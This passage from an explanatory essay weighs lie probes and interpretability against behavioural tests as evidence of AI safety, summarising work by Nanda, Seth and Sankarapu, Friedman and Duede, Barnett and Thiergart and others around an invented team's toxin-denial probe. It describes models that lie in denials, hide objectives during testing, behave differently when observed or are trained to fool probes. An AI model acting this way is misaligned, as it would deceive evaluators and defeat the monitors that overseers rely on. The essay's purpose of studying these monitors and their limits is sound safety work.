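A pessimist might also ask why researchers haven't already found more correct explanations if they are capable of finding them. Lipton considers this objection to science in general and replies that false theories are unsurprising early in a series that eventually reaches the truth. The study of lie probes is only a few years old, so the reply seems to apply. But if correct explanations tend to come late, the one the team has to decide about now may still be one of the early, false ones, even if the field eventually finds a correct one.

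The sensible response is to start with less confidence. If the team had given the belief-tracking hypothesis a starting probability of 20% instead of 50%, and kept the other two in the same proportion to each other, passing its test would have raised the chance of catching a false denial to about 66% instead of 83%. The guarantee from 59 labelled cases would not change, because it doesn't depend on any explanation.

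### What researchers recommend in practice

In 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests were likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, although he had once thought interpretability was a realistic route to them. It is especially hard to show that a model contains no mechanism for deception, because researchers may have missed one. He therefore recommends using interpretability alongside other methods, which may fail in different cases. For example, if two monitors each miss 20% of lies, together they miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they always miss the same lies.

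Nanda's team described a similar change in its own research in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* contrasts this approach with the one Leo Gao favours, a long-term search for circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao expects this deeper understanding to carry over when models change. If he is right, it would help a team that must otherwise collect new labels for every model. So far, though, explanations complete enough to guarantee a network's behaviour exist only for very small networks.

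Seth and Sankarapu are more worried about relying on behaviour. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. They argue that governments increasingly want evidence that behavioural tests cannot provide, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, since a model could conceal these during testing. They accept that behavioural tests are often enough for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or evidence that a model has some ability. Lee and colleagues likewise argue that interpretation could be a richer form of evaluation than behavioural scores, if we could trust it.

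Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial with three kinds of internal evidence: a linear probe, an experiment that changes activations, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum results in advance. An outside verifier would then repeat the work with a fixed amount of computing power and publish the outcome, whatever it was. They warn that internal evidence can be fragile too, because a probe may give consistent results without measuring what people think it measures. A company could also train its model to produce good probe results. If the trial fails, they want governments to ask for narrower claims.

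Their proposed minimum for the probe is an AUROC of 0.95, which is too low for many uses. The probe for false reports in *AgentDecept* exceeded that minimum and still missed most of the deceptive runs when false alarms had to be rare. A better requirement would be a minimum share of lies caught at a stated false-alarm rate, measured on the kind of case that the safety claim covers.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers can't tell what an internal state means without observing how the model behaves in many contexts. For example, a probe may not distinguish a model that believes a statement from one that merely accepts it. To accept a statement is to treat it as good enough to act on. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across contexts, whereas what someone accepts can depend on what is at stake.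 Researchers therefore have to vary the evidence and the stakes to tell the two apart.

They compare this to research on fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Scientists had studied how the fish responded to signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that these signals were mainly used for communication and that prey produced signals covering a smaller area. When they tested these smaller signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. The lesson for the invented team would be to test denials with different users, tools and earlier conversations.

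Friedman and Duede don't reject interpretability, and they recognise that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. Their advice is therefore compatible with Seth and Sankarapu's. The team can use varied behaviour to work out what an internal state means, then use that state to look for things the model's behaviour might hide.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) are stricter. In *Declare and Justify*, they want regulators to require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. Without that justification, they argue, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests. One such assumption is that evaluators have brought out everything the model can do. The toxin test depends on it, and the team wants to use the lie probe to justify it, so the probe's own assumptions belong on the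 list too.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify such assumptions when the danger is misuse by people, because evaluators can give themselves better access to the model than attackers would have. They do not see how developers could currently do so for models that might cause harm on their own initiative. A record of accurate forecasts would help, but none existed when they wrote, and developers may have few generations of models in which to build one before models become dangerous. If developers can't justify their assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart think regulators should halt development. Nanda also doubts that current methods can be made highly reliable, but he favors combining imperfect methods.

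According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully explaining how models work, but this has proved difficult. The team now gives priority to research that could help safety work immediately or within about 18 months, partly out of concern that reading models' outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic already uses monitors based on internal activations, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The invented company could treat its probe the same way, investigating every toxin denial that sets off the alarm and choosing safeguards that would still work if the model had known the method all along.
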